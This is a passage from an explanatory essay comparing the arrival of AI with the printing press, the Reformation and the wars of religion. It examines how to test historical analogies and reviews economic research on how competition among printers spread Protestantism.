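# The printing press, the wars of religion and other historical analogies for managing the arrival of AI

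## The printing press, the wars of religion and the comparison with AI

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, about 1450. In 1517 Martin Luther set off the Reformation, which split western Christianity, and between the 1520s and 1648 Europeans fought a long series of wars partly over religion. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often cite these events. *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026) discusses why Silicon Valley is so fond of the comparison. Ada Palmer, a historian of early modern Europe at the University of Chicago, thinks that people in technology like to believe their inventions speed history up, and says they ask her whether the world has had six Gutenberg revolutions in a row, ten years apart. The podcaster Salim Ismail talks of twenty Gutenberg presses running at once, and Steven Boykey Sidley,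 a columnist for Daily Maverick, counted nineteen in October 2026.

The people who make the comparison mostly agree on what happened. They disagree about the moral.

### Reassurance, warning and practical advice

The reassuring version of the analogy is that every new medium has caused a panic and every panic has passed. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* covers nine cases: writing, the printing press, the bicycle, the telegraph, the Kodak camera, radio, television, video games, and the internet together with social media. Its one sentence on printing says that scholars feared cheap books would overwhelm Europe with information and corrupt its morals, and that the Reformation, mass literacy and modern science followed. It does not mention the wars of religion. The article grants that AI may take some jobs and that this will hurt the people who lose them,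 but it treats the historical record as very nearly one-sided. Kauffmann (2026), in *The “AI Slop” Panic Is Nothing New*, makes the same argument from the typewriter, which professional writers in 1868 expected to flood society with bad prose. Kauffmann accepts that deepfakes and automated junk are real problems, but objects that gatekeepers predict ruin whenever a new tool makes information cheaper.

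A bolder form of this argument leaves out the panic and starts from the benefits. Printing put knowledge in everyone's hands, the reasoning goes, so AI will do something similarly good. Sonja Drimmer, a historian of art and of the book, takes the title of *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge* (Drimmer, 2025) from a slogan she attributes to promoters of AI, including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. She notes that they seldom specify what good AI will do. She also disputes the claim about printing, since a press achieves little without paper, roads and a public that can already read.

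Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor who wrote *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, a history of the age of print, is a more careful optimist. In a 2023 interview for the World Economic Forum's podcast, he said that people eventually figured print out, and he mentioned the Thirty Years' War and the peasant wars as troubles on the way to a good result. He is confident that societies can do as well with AI, though he added that he was not predicting that they will. He takes comfort in how slowly the change is happening, because if it has barely begun, there is still time to shape it.

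The warning version uses the same events but emphasizes the period between the printing press and the scientific revolution. Its best-known proponent is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose book *Nexus* (2024) is a history of information networks. In an interview carried that September by PBS (2024), the American public broadcaster, he called it a myth that Gutenberg's press brought Europe the scientific revolution. Almost two hundred years separated the two, and in his account the main effects of print during those years were religious wars and witch hunts, because the books that sold were religious tracts and manuals for hunting witches, while hardly anyone read Copernicus. In Coconote's transcript of the conversation, *Yuval Noah Harari on Information and AI*, he argues that making information cheaper to produce mostly yields more junk. Sorting out the reliable part, he says, takes costly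 institutions, such as newspapers and scientific associations, which early modern Europe needed two centuries to build.

Sidley's column is a milder case. He credits the press with the Reformation, the scientific revolution, the newspaper and the nation-state, but also blames it for more than a century of exceptionally nasty religious wars. He worries about the pace of AI. Europe's institutions had decades to understand the effects of printing and govern it, and he doubts that anyone will have that long this time.

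The practical version is that a society can manage the next transition better if it knows how the last one went. Palmer takes this view. She hosts a podcast, *A Short History of Saving The World*, with the editor Angus Hervey. The notes to its first episode, "How the World Survives Information Revolutions", present the Renaissance as a source of clues for the present, and their list of topics includes why censorship rarely works. In the interview with Erkers, she also attacks what she calls Great Forces history, in which impersonal forces drive events and nobody's choices matter, which would make such advice pointless. Her fellow guest, the novelist Ken Liu, adds that inevitability is a handy excuse for people with power, who can present themselves as mere agents of history.

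On the World Economic Forum podcast, Jarvis cited a 1998 paper by James Dewar for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. As Jarvis summarises it, Dewar concluded that countries that tried to control the press fell behind in their general development, and that it is better to reach a technology's unintended consequences quickly so that people can start dealing with them. Jarvis himself recommends spending less effort on hunting down bad material and more on building institutions that find and support good material. Although Harari is gloomy about the sixteenth century, he warns his listeners against technological determinism. He wants governments to ban software that passes itself off as human and to hold companies liable for what their algorithms do.

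So one person can hold two of these views without contradiction, and Jarvis and Harari both do. But the views lean on different facts. Reassurance depends on how the story ended. The warning depends on printing having actually helped to cause the wars, and the practical advice is worth something only if particular choices, by rulers or printers or readers, changed how things went. (Harari has a further claim, that AI makes decisions where a press only prints what people choose, as he told Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. It cuts against every version, his own included.)

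### The Empire and the Reformation

European printing with metal type and the Reformation both began in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of princes, bishops and self-governing cities in Central Europe. It had several hundred members, and seven of the most important princes elected the emperor. One of these electors was the archbishop of Mainz, Gutenberg's city, who was both a churchman and the ruler of a territory. From 1438 the electors almost always chose a member of the Habsburg family, who ruled Austria and other lands. The emperor could summon the members to an assembly, the diet, and issue decrees, but he relied on the princes and cities to enforce them. A prince who disliked an imperial order could often ignore it. Emperor Charles V outlawed Luther in 1521, but Luther's own prince, Frederick of Saxony, hid him in a castle.

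The Reformation split the western church into several churches. In October 1517 Luther, who taught theology at Wittenberg in Saxony, issued ninety-five theses, short propositions for academic debate, against the sale of indulgences. Indulgences were certificates in which the church promised to reduce the punishment due for sins, and printers in Mainz had been printing the forms since 1454. The dispute soon moved from money to authority. Luther held that scripture stood above the pope and that faith alone saved the believer, and the pope excommunicated him in 1521. Princes and city councils who sided with Luther also took over the churches in their territories. In the Swiss cities Huldrych Zwingli, and later John Calvin, led a separate movement that historians call Reformed. By the middle of the century western Christians belonged to rival confessions, meaning churches with their own written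 creeds, and the largest were the Catholic, the Lutheran and the Reformed. A ruler's confession was by then a matter of law and foreign policy as well as conscience.

### The timeline

Starting the history of printing in Mainz is a rather European convention. Printers in East Asia were using carved woodblocks by the eighth century, as Drimmer points out. In China, Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s. Korean printers produced the *Jikji*, a Buddhist text and the oldest surviving book printed with movable metal type, in 1377. The comparison with AI still nearly always starts with Gutenberg, because the Reformation and the wars of religion came after his press.

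| Date | Event | Years after 1450 |
|---|---|---|
| about 1450 | Gutenberg's press at work in Mainz | 0 |
| 1517 | Luther's ninety-five theses | 67 |
| 1524–25 | German Peasants' War, a mass rising that the princes crushed | 74–75 |
| 1555 | Peace of Augsburg: princes of the Empire may choose between Catholic and Lutheran worship for their lands | 105 |
| 1562–98 | French Wars of Religion, between Catholics and the Reformed | 112–148 |
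| 1618–48 | Thirty Years' War, which ends with the Peace of Westphalia | 168–198 |
| 1710 | First copyright statute, in Britain | 260 |

The printing revolution was slow. Sixty-seven years separated the Mainz press of 1450 from Luther's protest in 1517, and part of the reason was commercial. According to Dwarkesh Patel's summary of what he learned from Palmer, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*, paper was expensive, so a printer had to spend heavily on a batch of perhaps three hundred copies before selling any. Gutenberg, in a small inland town where few people could use a Bible, went bankrupt. The trade took off in Venice, where a printer could give ten copies to each of thirty ship captains bound for different cities. By 1500, according to Daily Maverick, presses had appeared in some 250 to 280 European towns and had produced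 perhaps 20 million volumes, for a continent of about 70 million people. Cheap pamphlets, which Luther's quarrel made famous, came later.

### How long the transition lasted

A transition period is the time between a technology's introduction and the point at which laws, institutions and habits have adjusted to it. Everyone in this debate has such a period in mind, even if they don't use the term. Its start date is fairly easy to agree on, apart from the argument about East Asia, but its end date is a judgement about when people had adjusted well enough.

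The idea that societies take time to adjust to inventions is known as cultural lag, a term the American sociologist William Ogburn introduced in his book *Social Change* (1922). Ogburn observed that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different speeds. Tools and machines, which he called material culture, tend to change first. The laws, customs and beliefs that people use to live with the machines, which he called adaptive culture, change later, and in the interval the two fit badly. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Factory machinery was maiming American workers decades before the states began passing compensation laws around 1910. Until then, an injured worker generally had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault.

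Economists use the term general-purpose technology for one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the trades that adopt it. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought the term into wide use in a 1995 paper, and electricity and the steam engine are the usual examples. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar count printing as one too, in a 2005 book on long-term growth. Such a technology changes one trade after another, so society adjusts to it with many separate lags. Printing needed a new kind of bookseller, a new law of property in texts and new habits of reading, which developed at different times.

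That leaves a wide choice of closing dates. Counting to the Peace of Augsburg, which gave two confessions a legal way to coexist in the Empire, gives a transition of 105 years. A well-informed German in 1600 might have agreed that the transition was over, since the Empire had no general war for sixty-three years after that peace. Counting to the end of the Thirty Years' War, which followed, gives 198 years. Jarvis says print became so ordinary that people stopped thinking of it as a technology only around 1600, with Montaigne's essays, the novels of Cervantes and the first newspapers. That gives 150 years. He also describes the copyright statute of 1710 as print's first real business model, and counting to that date gives 260 years. Starting from Luther's theses instead of the press shortens each figure by 67 years.

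The date of the benefits also depends on which event a historian picks. Harari's figure of almost two hundred years runs to what he calls the flowering of the scientific revolution. A historian who dated the new science from 1543, when Copernicus published his book on the motions of the planets, would get 93 years, with most of the religious wars still to come.

Any estimate of how far along the present transition is also depends on the starting date. In 2023, Jarvis counted from the commercial web browser, which he put roughly a third of a century earlier, and concluded that the world had reached about 1480 in Gutenberg years. Books then still imitated manuscripts, without title pages or page numbers, and Luther was not yet born. Palmer would start earlier. She told Erkers that the computer is the one Gutenberg revolution, and that generative AI is a late wave of it, after the personal computer,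 the internet, the mobile phone and social media. If the count starts with the first mass-market personal computers, in 1977, then 2026 corresponds to 1499. If it starts with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, then 2026 corresponds to 1454, when Gutenberg was still printing his Bible.

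## How to test an argument from a historical analogy

Whichever dates one picks, the arguments from printing to AI have the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by the philosopher Paul Bartha, calls the known case the source and the case one wants to learn about the target. With F for the features the two share and Q for the outcome, the argument runs:

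1. The source has F, and it also has Q.
2. The target has F.
3. So expect Q in the target.

A blunt version of the warning is an argument from analogy: printing led to a century of war, and AI is also an information technology, so we should expect war. Both premises can be true and the conclusion still false, because an argument from analogy gives its conclusion only some support, and sometimes very little.

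An argument from a historical analogy needs more support if it aims to show that an outcome is probable than if it aims only to show that an idea deserves investigation. Darwin used analogy for the second purpose. He wrote in 1860 that the likeness between breeders' selection and natural selection made his theory probable only "in some very slight degree", and he then tested the theory against a large number of facts. Likewise, it is much easier to defend the conclusion that the risk of war deserves investigation than the conclusion that war is probable.

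### Which likenesses count

The usual vocabulary for analogies goes back to John Maynard Keynes's 1921 work on probability. The philosopher Mary Hesse set it out as a two-column table in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). The positive analogy consists of the likenesses people already accept, and the negative analogy consists of the accepted differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not have, and any prediction comes from these.

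| | Printing in Europe (source) | AI (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Made text much cheaper to produce | Makes text much cheaper to produce |
| Negative analogy | Copied what people had written | Composes text itself |
| Negative analogy | Took decades to spread across one continent | Spread around the world in a few years |
| Neutral analogy | Wars of religion followed | Nobody knows yet |

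Hesse read such a table in two directions. The rows show the likenesses and differences between the cases, and each column shows the connections within a single case, above all what caused what. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant added something to the probability of the conclusion, a rule that uses only the rows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects any rule that only counts likenesses, citing an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same color as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one color often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. Similarly, Gutenberg went bankrupt and so have some AI companies, but that likeness is no evidence about whether AI will lead to war.

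Hesse therefore required a causal connection, in the source, between the shared features and the outcome. Bartha thinks this is slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and guessed that lightning too would be drawn to metal points. The guess was reasonable, even though he knew only of a strong correlation between the twelve properties and this attraction, not a cause linking them. But Franklin could propose an experiment to test his guess. The causal requirement is harder to avoid for historians of printing, because they have only one Reformation to study.

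She also ruled out analogies in which the two cases differ in something essential. For instance, physicists modeled heat as a fluid until they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Bartha objects that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. The fact that a press ran on muscle and a data center runs on electricity matters when forecasting power bills, but not when forecasting war. A difference is relevant, and weakens the analogy, if it affects the cause of the predicted outcome.

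Some differences between two cases strengthen an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and people have argued from this that Mars may have had life. Since the microbes survive despite the cold, the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, which was warmer and less like Antarctica. Sidley's worry about the pace of AI has the same structure. If the slow spread of printing gave Europe's rulers time to contain some of the trouble, a technology that spreads faster makes trouble more likely.

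### The five tests

Hesse and Bartha deal with the middle of the argument, where a cause in one case has to carry over to another. A historical analogy can also fail because the history is wrong, because someone chose the cases for their endings, or because a different case would have served as well. That gives five tests, in this order:

1. Is the history true?
2. Did F cause Q, judging by cases with F and cases without it?
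3. Does the target share F?
4. Did someone pick the cases because they ended well?
5. Would another, equally fair analogy give the opposite answer?

The first test, whether the historical claim is true, sounds obvious, but people constantly skip it. Drimmer observes that opponents of AI hype attack the AI half of the comparison and leave "the printing press democratized knowledge" unchallenged. She examines each word of that slogan. If printing means pressing marks into a surface, the cylinder seals of ancient Mesopotamia did it thousands of years before the press. Democratization means giving more people political representation, whereas the press made a commodity cheaper, and the spread of some violent commodities harms democracy. Words on paper are also not the same thing as knowledge, since a lot of what printers sold was rubbish. She is right that this is a slogan. But her criticism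 doesn't refute the more modest claim that presses made books cheaper and far more numerous, which supports a similarly modest prediction about AI.

The claim that "printing led to a century of war" needs to be narrowed in a similar way. There were separate wars in different countries, and the Holy Roman Empire had a long peace after 1555. Popular stories about the harm of restricting printing also need checking, such as the story of the Ottoman ban, which historians dispute.

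The second test is whether the press in fact led to the wars. The Hussites of Bohemia fought a religious war from 1419 to 1434, before Gutenberg had a press, so Europeans did not need print to fight over doctrine. Venice, where the printing trade flourished, had no religious civil war. Korean printers had metal type before Gutenberg did, and no Reformation followed there. These cases don't rule out the press as a cause, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never get it and some non-smokers do. The test requires comparing how often war came, and how long it lasted, in places with presses and in otherwise similar places without them. Similar places are hard to find, because printers settled in rich trading towns that differed from their neighbors in many other ways.

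If printing passes the earlier tests, the third is to identify which feature of it did the damage. "Information technology" is too broad an answer, since it also covers clay tablets and spreadsheets. A historian who blames print usually has something narrower in mind, for example that cheap pamphlets let dissenting preachers reach a public that the church had largely had to itself, faster than any ruler could stop them. AI has to share that feature, but it doesn't otherwise have to resemble a press. The psychologist Dedre Gentner, who has studied analogy since the 1980s, defines it in *Analogy* (2025) as the same system of relations holding between two sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. The test should therefore compare the press's position toward pope and emperor with AI's position toward whoever holds authority now.

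### Cases that ended well

Survivorship bias is the error of judging only from the cases that survived because the others are missing from the record. Reassuring arguments about AI are especially prone to it. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) reviews seven upheavals: writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. Makrehchi concludes that history offers no true singularities, meaning ruptures after which the familiar laws and institutions stop working, because societies absorbed each shock into new institutions. Makrehchi does acknowledge that AI carries extreme risks at the margin. The paper describes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, as a massive demographic shift that states and markets absorbed.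 Spain's state and markets did absorb it, but the Aztec and Inca states collapsed. A survey that counts only the institutions still standing afterwards will always make institutions look resilient.

Some people want to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a record that contains none. The standard method is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened k times in n trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next trial at (k + 1)/(n + 2). Ten technological transitions without a catastrophe give a chance of (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 1/12, that the next one will be catastrophic.

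The rule follows from assuming that p, the unknown chance of catastrophe in any one transition, is equally likely at the start to have any value from 0 to 1. The probability of ten safe transitions is (1 − p)^10, so the record makes low values of p more credible than high ones. The average of p, weighted by that probability, is the integral of p(1 − p)^10 divided by the integral of (1 − p)^10, both taken from 0 to 1. This is 1/132 divided by 1/11, or 1/12.

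The result depends heavily on which cases are listed. Makrehchi's seven cases would give 1/9, and the nine moral panics in Dossier's article would give 1/11. The calculation also assumes that the next transition resembles the earlier ones, which is the point in dispute.

A worse problem arises if the catastrophe would have left nobody to count it. Imagine a thousand worlds in which every transition carries a one-in-four chance of ending everything. After ten transitions, about 56 worlds remain. Historians in each of them see ten safe transitions out of ten and, using Laplace's rule, estimate the risk of the next one at 1/12, when the true risk is three times that. Historians in a thousand much safer worlds would see the same record and make the same estimate. Every world that still has historians has a clean record, so they can't tell from the record alone which kind of world they live in.

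Philosophers dispute how far this reasoning goes. Safe worlds leave more survivors than dangerous ones, so someone still alive after ten rounds of Russian roulette may reasonably suspect that the gun was empty. On that view the 1/12 figure can stand, but it offers little reassurance because it depends on an unsettled dispute.

The wars of religion killed millions of people, but many others survived to write about them, so this extreme form of the bias does not apply here. The blunt argument has the opposite fault. Whoever made it chose printing from all the information technologies in history because terrible wars followed it.

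### Rival analogies

The electric telegraph was also an information technology. It spread across Europe in the middle of the nineteenth century, and the continent had no general war between 1815 and 1914. If the wars that followed the printing press are a reason to expect AI to bring war, the peace that accompanied the telegraph is just as good a reason to expect AI to bring peace. Neither argument is any good until someone specifies how the technology caused the war or the peace.

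Better analogies can also conflict. In *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe* (2026), the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat prefers a different event from Luther's lifetime. He compares AI to the Americas in about 1500, when Europeans relied on reports from adventurers who had every reason to exaggerate. Columbus might have found some profitable islands, continents over which empires would rise and fall, or the Fountain of Youth. Douthat matches these possibilities to the views that AI is another internet, that it is another Industrial Revolution, and that it will bring salvation or extinction. The middle view of the Americas turned out to be correct. As he says, nobody could have been certain of that in 1500, and it does not follow that the middle view of AI is correct too.

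Makrehchi combines three analogies, using nuclear technology to suggest strict safety rules, the Industrial Revolution to suggest retraining and competition policy, and fifty years of computing to suggest that a few companies will dominate production while almost everyone gets to use the product. All three can be sound because they concern different outcomes. Analogies conflict only when two of them pass the earlier tests and still give different predictions for the same outcome. The forecast should then be wide enough to include both predictions.

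In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas gathered 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what its side effects are. His summary list includes brains, aliens, parrots, the new electricity and nuclear weapons, but not the printing press. People already use some of these analogies in court. Artists suing the makers of image generators have called these programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Others reply that a generator is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting, which would mean that training it is fair use or outside copyright law.

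Maas thinks that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That is reasonable when the analogy is used to frame a lawsuit, but an analogy used to predict a war is wrong if the war doesn't happen.

### What officials do with analogies

People in government do use analogies to make decisions. The best-known study is *Analogies at War* (Khong 1992), for which the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong interviewed senior officials and read declassified documents about the American decision to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Khong argues that leaders use analogies to make decisions as well as to justify them afterwards, whereas skeptics had suspected that they only did the latter. He argues that three analogies can account for the choices made on Vietnam: Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938; Korea, where American troops had fought off a communist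 invasion; and Dien Bien Phu, where the Vietnamese defeated the French in 1954. He also draws on psychology to explain why policymakers so often use analogies badly.

In October 1964, George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote a long memorandum on how South Vietnam differed from Korea. The United Nations had backed the Korean war, South Korea had a stable government, and North Korea had openly sent an army across the border. Ball did not persuade his colleagues, and the United States later sent troops to Vietnam.

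Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard wanted officials to make a routine of listing how a past case resembles the present one and how it differs. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) still dominated discussion of history and policy thirty years later, according to Brookings (2016). *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato 2024) describes the procedure. Officials first sort their information about the present situation into the known, the unclear and the presumed. When somebody brings up a past case, they write down its likenesses and differences, and May advised them to keep talking until they had at least three of each. They should also put odds on the outcomes they expect and ask what new evidence would change their minds. For the argument from printing, the most important entry in the presumed column would be that print caused the wars.

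Neustadt and May used the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as their model of good practice. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped to turn Kennedy against the strike. The advisers dropped weaker parallels with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade. But this is only one success, and the team did not have Neustadt and May's lists, which were published twenty-four years later. Donato himself thinks it would be simplistic to credit a good use of history with ending the crisis. A sound decision can also have poor history behind it. Neustadt and May supported Truman's decision to send troops to Korea in 1950, but the New York Review of Books review of their book mentions his habit of drawing false analogies from the past.

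Three likenesses and three differences satisfy May's rule even if none of the six has anything to do with the outcome, a weakness Hesse would have spotted. Making the lists slows people down and gets the material onto paper, but someone still has to ask what caused what.

An analogy may have a modest effect on opinion. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". The "beast" group leaned toward tougher policing and the "virus" group put more weight on public-health measures, but a majority in both groups favored law and order.

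### Deciding without a precedent

Even an argument against using historical analogies for AI can rely on precedent. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) comes close to rejecting such analogies. It argues that modern AI is a fundamentally new concept, and that nobody understands it well enough to make confident analogies. This is a fair complaint about articles that claim AI is nothing new. But AI builds on ideas from the 1950s, and the post defends its novelty by appealing to precedent, noting that people have seen "time and again" that in science "more is different".

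It is hard to see what anyone could appeal to other than history. Donato quotes the historian Robert Crowcroft, who sees the past as the only source of information about what works and what does not. An outline on the uses of history from NASA, the American space agency, notes that people use history in daily decisions, "usually subconsciously". Proposals for new institutions can also rest on unstated precedents. Institute for Law & AI cites proposals to model an AI body on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs, or on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Each implies a comparison between AI and that organization's own subject. Regulators who call an AI system a "product" inherit the assumptions of product-safety law, which can miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing the system.

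A minister who refuses every comparison and waits for better evidence is also relying on a precedent, the earlier technologies for which waiting did little harm. Once the minister names these technologies, other people can ask about those for which delay was very harmful.

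## How cheaper printing helped the Reformation spread

The warning about print makes two causal claims, that the press helped to bring about the Reformation and that the wars followed from it. Historians have argued over the first claim for centuries. More recently, economists have tested it by comparing hundreds of cities with and without presses. In their account, metal type made books cheaper, and rival printers looked for something new to sell. Luther supplied it in short German pamphlets, and preachers and city councils acted on them.

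### Metal type and the price of books

A scribe copied one book at a time. A printer had to buy metal letters and pay someone to set them into pages, but after that each extra copy cost little more than the paper, ink and labor needed to print it. In 1483, for example, the Ripoli press in Italy spent three florins on setting every twenty pages of Plato's dialogues and printed almost a thousand copies. A good scribe could charge one florin for copying twenty pages once. These figures come from *New Media and Market Structure* (2017), a preliminary draft by Jeremiah Dittmar, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Skipper Seabold, a data scientist.

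The recipe for the metal used to make type was a trade secret. According to Jared Rubin's preprint *Printing and Protestants* (2012), Gutenberg and his assistants were the only printers for about a decade, until a Bible appeared in Strasbourg in 1459. Apprentices and business partners then carried the technique outward from Mainz, first to the big trading cities and later to university towns. By 1500, 60 of the 100 largest cities in Europe had a press. The church, one of the printers' best early customers, ordered service books, papal decrees, indulgence forms and appeals for a crusade against the Turks.

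Dittmar and Seabold collected archival prices of handwritten and printed books. They report on the LSE business blog that the price of a book fell by 2.4% a year for over a hundred years after Gutenberg. Part of that fall came from changes in the books, such as their format, illustrations and number of ink colors. After adjusting for such differences, they put the fall at 1.7% a year.

These small annual declines compound. At 2.4% a year, the price of a 100-coin book would fall to about 9 coins in a century, a drop of about 91%. At 1.7%, the rate adjusted for quality, the drop is about 82%. If the rate was steady from 1450, books had lost about four-fifths of their price by 1517, when Luther issued his theses, or about two-thirds after adjusting for quality. The press was not the only cause, since papermakers also improved their methods.

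Estimates of how many books the early printers had made by 1500 range from about 8 million, which Rubin takes from the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, to the 20 million that Daily Maverick gives. The British Library's catalog of fifteenth-century printing lists roughly 30,000 editions, but records of print runs are rare. An average run of 270 copies would give 8 million books, and 670 would give 20 million. Even the lower figure may exceed the number of books that Europe's scribes had produced in the previous thousand years.

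### Rival printers

Most of what printers produced before 1500 was religious and in Latin, and much of it served the church, so cheaper books would not necessarily have helped Luther. Dittmar and Seabold think competition between printers explains why so many of them took up his cause.

Books were heavy and expensive to move between cities. There was no copyright, so a printer who heard of a successful pamphlet elsewhere would reprint it instead of ordering copies. Each city was therefore largely its own market. When one more printing firm entered that market, book prices there fell by 25%, as much as they fell in about twelve years under the general trend.

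Printers who could not profit by competing on price tried to offer something their rivals did not. One printer in a city usually held the contract for the council's official work, and in the early 1520s most councils were hostile to Luther. Dittmar and Seabold (2015) point out in *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* that a printer with that contract could lose it by publishing Luther, while a second or third printer in the same town had less to fear. None of the official printers they could identify was an early supporter of the Reformation.

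Dittmar and Seabold studied over 108,000 books and pamphlets from German-speaking Europe, many by unknown authors. Sixteenth-century titles were long, often over 140 characters, so they trained a statistical model on the titles of works by known Protestants and Catholics and used it to classify the rest by religious side. They then compared more than 190 cities and towns, of which 55 had printing before 1517. The typical printing city had two firms. One additional firm just before the Reformation was associated with about 20% more Protestant content afterwards, and the biggest difference was between cities with two or three firms and those with one or none.

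This comparison can't establish cause, because a rich and open-minded city might have both attracted printers and favoured Luther. Dittmar and Seabold therefore used the deaths of master printers, which changed competition for reasons unrelated to a city's opinions. A master ran his firm in person and often had an agreement with his rivals to keep prices up or newcomers out. In Venice, two leading printers formed a syndicate of this kind in 1480, but both died within a year and it collapsed. *New media, competition and growth* (2015), an earlier study by Dittmar, followed more than 7,000 firms in over 300 European cities. It found that when an owner died, his firm printed much less, but new firms moved in and the city as a whole printed more.

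Dittmar and Seabold found that cities that lost a printer shortly before 1517 later produced more Protestant works than similar cities that did not. Competition is the likely reason, because the timing of a printer's death had little to do with local opinion of the pope. *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) confirms the link between competition and content with the same method. In the 2017 draft, cities with such deaths also went on to print more Catholic titles, though the increase was smaller than for Protestant titles. Competition seems to have increased religious argument in general, and the Protestants gained more from it.

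In cities under a feudal lord, the number of printers strongly predicted whether the city would pass laws reforming its church. The link was fairly weak in self-governing free cities, perhaps because people there could already spread new ideas without much help from competition between printers.

### Pamphlets, preachers and councils

Luther first circulated his theses privately, but printers in several cities soon published them. Between 1517 and 1520 he wrote thirty publications, which according to Rubin sold more than 300,000 copies. A typical Reformation pamphlet had around eight pages, which a printer could get from one sheet of paper folded twice. It was cheap to buy and easy to hide. A printer could sell it within days, while a Bible tied up his money for years. The pope's defenders published much of their reply in Latin and had no common strategy until the Council of Trent, the church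 assembly that first met in 1545.

Even in the cities, perhaps only 30% of people could read. Writers composed pamphlets to be read aloud in public places, so they also reached people who could not read. Pedlars called out the titles to attract buyers. Many publications carried woodcuts, some of them insulting caricatures of the pope.

The most important readers were priests. In most cities, Rubin writes, a small group of educated clergy took up Luther's or Zwingli's message and could preach it from the pulpit because they already held church posts. In the 1520s such preachers won over Saxon and central German towns such as Zwickau and Eisenach, and they later helped convert larger cities such as Strasbourg and Lübeck. In Zurich, print and preaching worked closely together. During Lent in 1522, a printer and his workers broke the fast by eating sausages in Zwingli's presence. The authorities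 arrested the printer, and Zwingli defended him in a sermon that was then published as a pamphlet.

City councils made the change permanent. In Strasbourg and Ulm, the councils brought in reforming preachers. Elsewhere, craftsmen and lesser merchants, who had money but little political power, pushed reluctant councils to act. Some councillors were sincere converts, and some wanted the church's property. From the 1520s, councils passed laws that reorganized worship, poor relief and schooling. Of the 65 imperial cities, 50 accepted the Reformation at least for a time.

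Outside those cities the decision usually lay with a prince, who had to consider what the emperor might do to him. The economist Davide Cantoni found in *Adopting a new religion* (2011) that the spread of Protestantism depended more on such calculations than on a shortage of preachers or of knowledge about the new creed. Converting was safer for a prince if a strong neighbor had already done so. *Causes and Consequences of the Protestant Reformation* (Becker, Pfaff and Rubin, 2016), a survey of the research, reports that a typical increase (one standard deviation) in the share of neighboring princes who had converted made a prince 17 percentage points more likely to follow.

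### Luther's letters and students

Luther reached people through personal ties as well as pamphlets. *Multiplex network ties and the spatial diffusion of radical innovations* (Becker, Hsiao and colleagues, including Rubin, 2020) reconstructs his network from the cities to which he sent letters, the places he visited and the home towns of the students who came to Wittenberg. It then tests whether cities with these ties were more likely to become Protestant.

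Luther's personal ties helped the Reformation spread, but they cannot explain all of it. In *Martin Luther's networks*, Becker and Rubin simulate the spread and find that Luther would have needed an implausible power to convert his contacts for his network to account for the whole of it. Ordinary trade could not have spread the movement by itself either, because Wittenberg was poorly connected to the Empire's trade routes. The two together explain much more. Luther's friends and former students established the new faith in scattered cities, and it spread from there along merchants' roads.

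In an earlier study described in the 2016 survey, Hyojoung Kim and Steven Pfaff estimated how much students mattered. They counted the students from each town at Wittenberg and at Basel, another center of reform, between 1517 and 1522. Among towns of equal size, having about 2.7 times as many students at these universities nearly tripled a town's odds of reform (the chance that it reformed divided by the chance that it did not). That would raise a one-in-three chance to about 60%. Ties to the Catholic universities of Cologne and Louvain cut the odds by 41%.

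These findings fit well with the idea that print helped the Reformation spread, since a pamphlet from Wittenberg probably had more effect in a town where somebody knew its author and would defend him. But they also make it harder to tell how much of the spread was due to the press, because a well-connected city might have had printers, students and letters from Luther all at once.

### Cities with a press and cities without

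Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the published version of the 2012 preprint, is the best-known attempt to measure the effect of the press itself. Rubin concludes that having a press by 1500 raised a city's chance of being Protestant in 1600 by at least 29 percentage points. The preprint describes his method.

Rubin collected data on 756 cities in western and central Europe, recording whether each had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. In a simple comparison, 29.8% of the cities with a press were Protestant by 1600, against 35.1% of those without one, which is the opposite of what his theory predicts.

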